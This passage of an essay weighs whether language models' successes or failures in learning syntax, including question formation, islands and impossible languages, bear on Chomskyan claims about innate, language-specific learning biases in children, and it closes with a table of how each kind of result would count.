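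This reply to Murphy and colleagues also applies to successes. If a model can fail an explicit question and still have a grammar, it can also pass one without having acquired a grammar. Forming an enciphered plural from a stated rule, answering Camlang questions with the book in the prompt and winning an olympiad medal are all examples of explicit analysis. Chomsky's claims are about the untaught knowledge that lets a small child ask questions. He allowed that people might work out even an impossible language as a puzzle, so a model's skill at such puzzles doesn't contradict him.

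### Why success and failure count differently

A network that starts from random weights has no first language, so its results can bear more directly on how children learn language. *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing* (Baroni, 2021) collects statements by researchers who reason this way. For example, Warstadt and colleagues wrote in 2019 that if networks without built-in linguistic knowledge matched people on some part of grammar, this would limit how far the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument applies.

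Warstadt and Bowman later argued that a model's successes mean more than its failures. The reason is that Chomsky's argument depends on the premise that no learner relying only on general abilities could learn the rule from the speech children hear. A single learner that does so refutes the premise, but a failure gives it little support, since another design or a better training procedure might have worked. For example, most of McCoy and colleagues' networks failed to learn the question rule, but Ahuja and colleagues' networks often learned it from the same sentences when they were trained to predict the whole sequence.

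A failure may also come from the input, since transcripts leave out much of what children hear and see. *Rich data drive generalization* (Lampinen, 2026) cites experiments in which networks with some access to meaning generalised better in syntax than networks without it.

*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) disputes the asymmetry, because a success proves nothing if the model could have passed the test in some other way. Kodner and colleagues give an example from BLiMP, the collection of minimal pairs. In two-thirds of its sentences on subject–verb agreement, the subject is right next to the verb. In the rest, such as "A niece of most senators hasn't descended most slopes", another noun comes between them, but the verb always agrees with the first noun. A network could therefore get full marks with the linear rule "agree with the first noun".

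Kodner and colleagues go further and call failures *more* informative than successes. They borrow a comparison with two clocks, one digital and one analogue, that look the same from outside. Similarly, a network may behave like a person but work quite differently inside. If it doesn't behave like a person, though, it can't be a correct model of one. For example, children learning English often say *feeled* for *felt*, but they hardly ever make the opposite mistake, such as *wang* for *winged*. Kodner and colleagues wrote in 2023 that networks still didn't reproduce this pattern after decades of attempts.

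The two sides are answering different questions. Kodner and colleagues want to know whether a network learns the way children do, and for that purpose a failure does count for more than a success. They compare language models to aeroplanes, from which we can learn little about how birds fly. The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, however, depends on whether any general learner *could* learn the rule from the same input. A network that did so would show that this is possible even if it learned differently from children, just as aeroplanes show that animals are not the only things that can fly.

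A success can also prove that a grammar is learnable but not show how the model learned it. Ambridge (2026), in *Mutually assured disruption*, takes language models as proof that a learner can acquire grammar from individual sentences without abstract rules or categories. The experiments in *Humans and transformer LMs* (2026) instead support an account in which the models learn abstractions first. If that account is right, the models' success shows that a learner can acquire grammar by starting with abstractions.

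The meaning of a result also depends on the amount of training text. Success after training on thousands of times more text than a child hears shows little about how children learn grammar, but a lack of data is then a less likely explanation for failure. When a network trains on only as much text as a child hears, success is more informative than failure.

Ziv and colleagues use this reasoning when they treat language models as proxies, not as theories of the human mind. A model stands in for the theory that children learn without any bias towards the particular patterns of human language. If the model fails to learn a rule despite having more text than a child, that probably counts against the theory, and if it succeeds with realistic text, the theory gains support. Ziv and colleagues think current models are of quite limited use as proxies, because the models differ from the learner they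 stand for. For instance, training may settle on a poor solution when a better one is available. The case for innate help becomes stronger if networks of very different designs all fail on a rule that every child masters.

### Do language models refute Chomsky?

Piantadosi, who had worked with Yang on the learner that writes its own grammars, drew the boldest conclusion. In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2023), he argued that the models had learned syntax from text despite a "relatively unconstrained" design, and that they undermine "virtually every strong claim for the innateness of language". He acknowledged that they need enormous amounts of text but expected researchers to find ways to train them on much less. His argument is most persuasive as one about the burden of proof. Linguists had said for decades that this kind of learning could not work. Since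 it does, they now have to show that it would fail on the smaller amount of language that children hear.

Kodner and colleagues argue that the networks do have constraints. They cite an experiment in which transformers learned a hierarchical rule from ambiguous data, while some older designs learned a linear rule from the same data. Baroni also concludes that networks are not blank slates. Piantadosi, who rejects Universal Grammar, suggests that building in certain biases or human limitations might help models learn from less text. Kodner and colleagues ask what those would be "if not some form of the Universal Grammar."

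The biases could be general ones, such as a smaller memory or a preference for short descriptions, whereas Piantadosi was mainly arguing against the idea that children need help specific to language. Models trained on about as many words as a child hears have since learned some rules and missed others, so his prediction about the amount of text remains open.

Katzir, a co-author of the proxy proposal, answered Piantadosi in *Why large language models are poor theories of human linguistic cognition* (2023) with objections that Ziv and colleagues restate. People can distinguish an unlikely sentence from an ungrammatical one, and their knowledge of a rule from their slips in applying it. A language model's probabilities mix these together. The models also don't explain why unrelated languages share so many patterns. These are good reasons to reject Piantadosi's proposal to replace linguistic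 theory with a language model. They matter less to the dispute about innateness, because a system can be a poor theory of the human mind and still be a counterexample to a claim about what can be learned.

### Soft biases and hard limits

Futrell and Mahowald draw a narrower conclusion than Piantadosi. They accept that learners need biases, some of which may be innate and even specific to language. But they argue that the success of general-purpose networks counts against the view that these biases *must* be specific to language and set hard limits on what can be learned. A large network can represent many kinds of patterns, and what it learns depends largely on its biases toward some of them, such as patterns that keep related words close together.

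In *You can't be neutral on a moving train*, Heinz and Rawski (2026) reply that these soft biases conceal hard ones. Every network has a fixed class of hypotheses, and the theory that Futrell and Mahowald rely on also assumes, among other things, that the examples are independent of each other. The biases also depend on the network's design and the task. Heinz and Rawski conclude that biases described as "domain-general" are really domain-specific biases of another sort.

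Futrell and Mahowald answer that, under these definitions, every possible learner has hard limits and domain-specific biases, so the terms no longer distinguish anything. They are right about the terms, since the question about children is whether some of the children's biases serve only language. But Heinz and Rawski also argue that a bias helps only if it matches what there is to learn, and the reply doesn't address this. Anyone who says a bias towards locality helps learners acquire grammar has to show which rules it favours, and it doesn't even favour English over English with its word order reversed.

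McCoy's syllable experiment offers one way to combine the two views. The theory behind the network's training rules out certain languages as impossible, but for the network they were only improbable, because it could still learn them from far more data. It is less clear whether such training can enable networks to learn from as little data as children do. Bowers and Mitchell argue that a later attempt of this kind, by McCoy and Griffiths, didn't greatly reduce the amount of data language models need.

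In *Large language models are not about natural language* (2026), Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues argue that human language builds hierarchical structures of thought, that children can do this even without relevant input, and that children can't acquire rules based on linear order. Language models, by contrast, analyse strings of words and readily learn linear patterns. The researchers conclude that the models are "useless for linguistics".

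Futrell and Mahowald respond that a system trained on strings may still represent hierarchical structure. Children receive only a stream of sound, yet nobody infers that they can represent only sounds. Another problem with the argument is that if models are too unlike people for us to learn anything about children from them, then we can't learn anything about children from a model's success with an impossible language.

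Bowers and Mitchell use the impossible languages more carefully. They reject language models as models of human learning because GPT-2 learns languages that people supposedly can't. They add that GPT-2's difficulty with some languages is no surprise, since any learner that does well on some kinds of data must do badly on others. Their inference is valid if people really can't learn the impossible languages. But that inability is a premise of their argument, so experiments with models can't also be evidence for it.

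### Evidence from children

Lidz and Howitt (2026) argue in *LLMs are not children* that the work on islands has tested too narrow a range of constructions. The question "What did the engineers ignore the claim that humans need?" is ungrammatical, and so is the statement "It is syntax that engineers ignore the claim that humans need". The same restriction applies to some comparisons, and it also appears in languages unrelated to English. Linguists explain all these cases with a single kind of structure, while a network has to learn each separately or discover what they share. When Howitt and colleagues gave a network extra examples like "It was syntax that the humans needed", it learned the restriction for that construction but lost it in another.

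This supports the claim that something specific to language guides children, though the support depends on the networks tested so far. Futrell and Mahowald reply that a model can show how language learning is possible even if it doesn't follow a child's path. They also allow for innate biases specific to language, so the disagreement is over where to look for biases first. Lidz and Howitt would start with grammar, and say the case for looking elsewhere rests on "hope, not evidence".

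Some of the best evidence that children contribute something of their own comes from deaf children rather than from models. *Beyond the data gap* (McDermott-Hinman and Feiman, 2026) describes deaf children who have no access to a sign language and invent their own systems of gestures. These systems mark distinctions, such as the one between nouns and verbs, which are missing or much weaker in their families' gestures. At a school for the deaf in Nicaragua, successive groups of pupils developed a shared system into a full language, each adding structure that the previous group hadn't used. The children can't have learned this structure from their input. It could come from a bias specific to language, or from the way people think about events and try to make themselves understood.

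### How each result would bear on the three claims

The table shows how each result should affect the views of someone undecided, provided that the test requires the rule and the result holds up in repeated runs. Because every learner has some bias, the table gives the first of the three claims in a stronger form, which is that children need more bias than an ordinary network has.

| Study | Result | Children need more bias than a network | Some of it is specific to language | It sets hard limits |
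|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, given rules or examples of an invented language | Success or failure | No change | No change | No change |
| Network trained from scratch on a child's amount of text, without the deciding sentences | Learns the rule | Lower | Lower for that rule | Slightly lower |
| | Fails | Slightly higher | Slightly higher | No change |
| Network trained from scratch on far more text than a child hears | Learns the rule | No change | No change | No change |
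| | Fails, whatever the design | Higher | Slightly higher | No change |
| Network with an added general bias, on a child's amount of text | Learns a rule that ordinary networks miss | Higher | Lower for that rule | No change |
| Network with an added bias specific to language, on a child's amount of text | Learns a rule that networks with general biases miss | Higher | Higher | No change |
| Networks trained from scratch on matched possible and impossible languages | Learn both equally well | Slightly higher | Slightly higher | No change |
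| | Learn the impossible one, but more slowly | No change | Slightly lower | Slightly lower |

If networks learn an impossible language as easily as a possible one, their biases can't explain why no human language has the impossible language's rules. Other possible explanations include history, the needs of communication, and a bias specific to language. If networks learn the impossible language more slowly, a general learning preference may partly explain why human languages lack those rules, and there is less need to assume a hard limit on which grammars people can learn.

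The table entry is "lower for that rule" because a supporter of innate grammar who can no longer use question formation as evidence can still cite island constraints or *wanna* contraction.

None of these results would make hard limits more likely. Experiments with models can show that a learner could acquire grammar without such limits, but evidence that children have them must come from studies of children.
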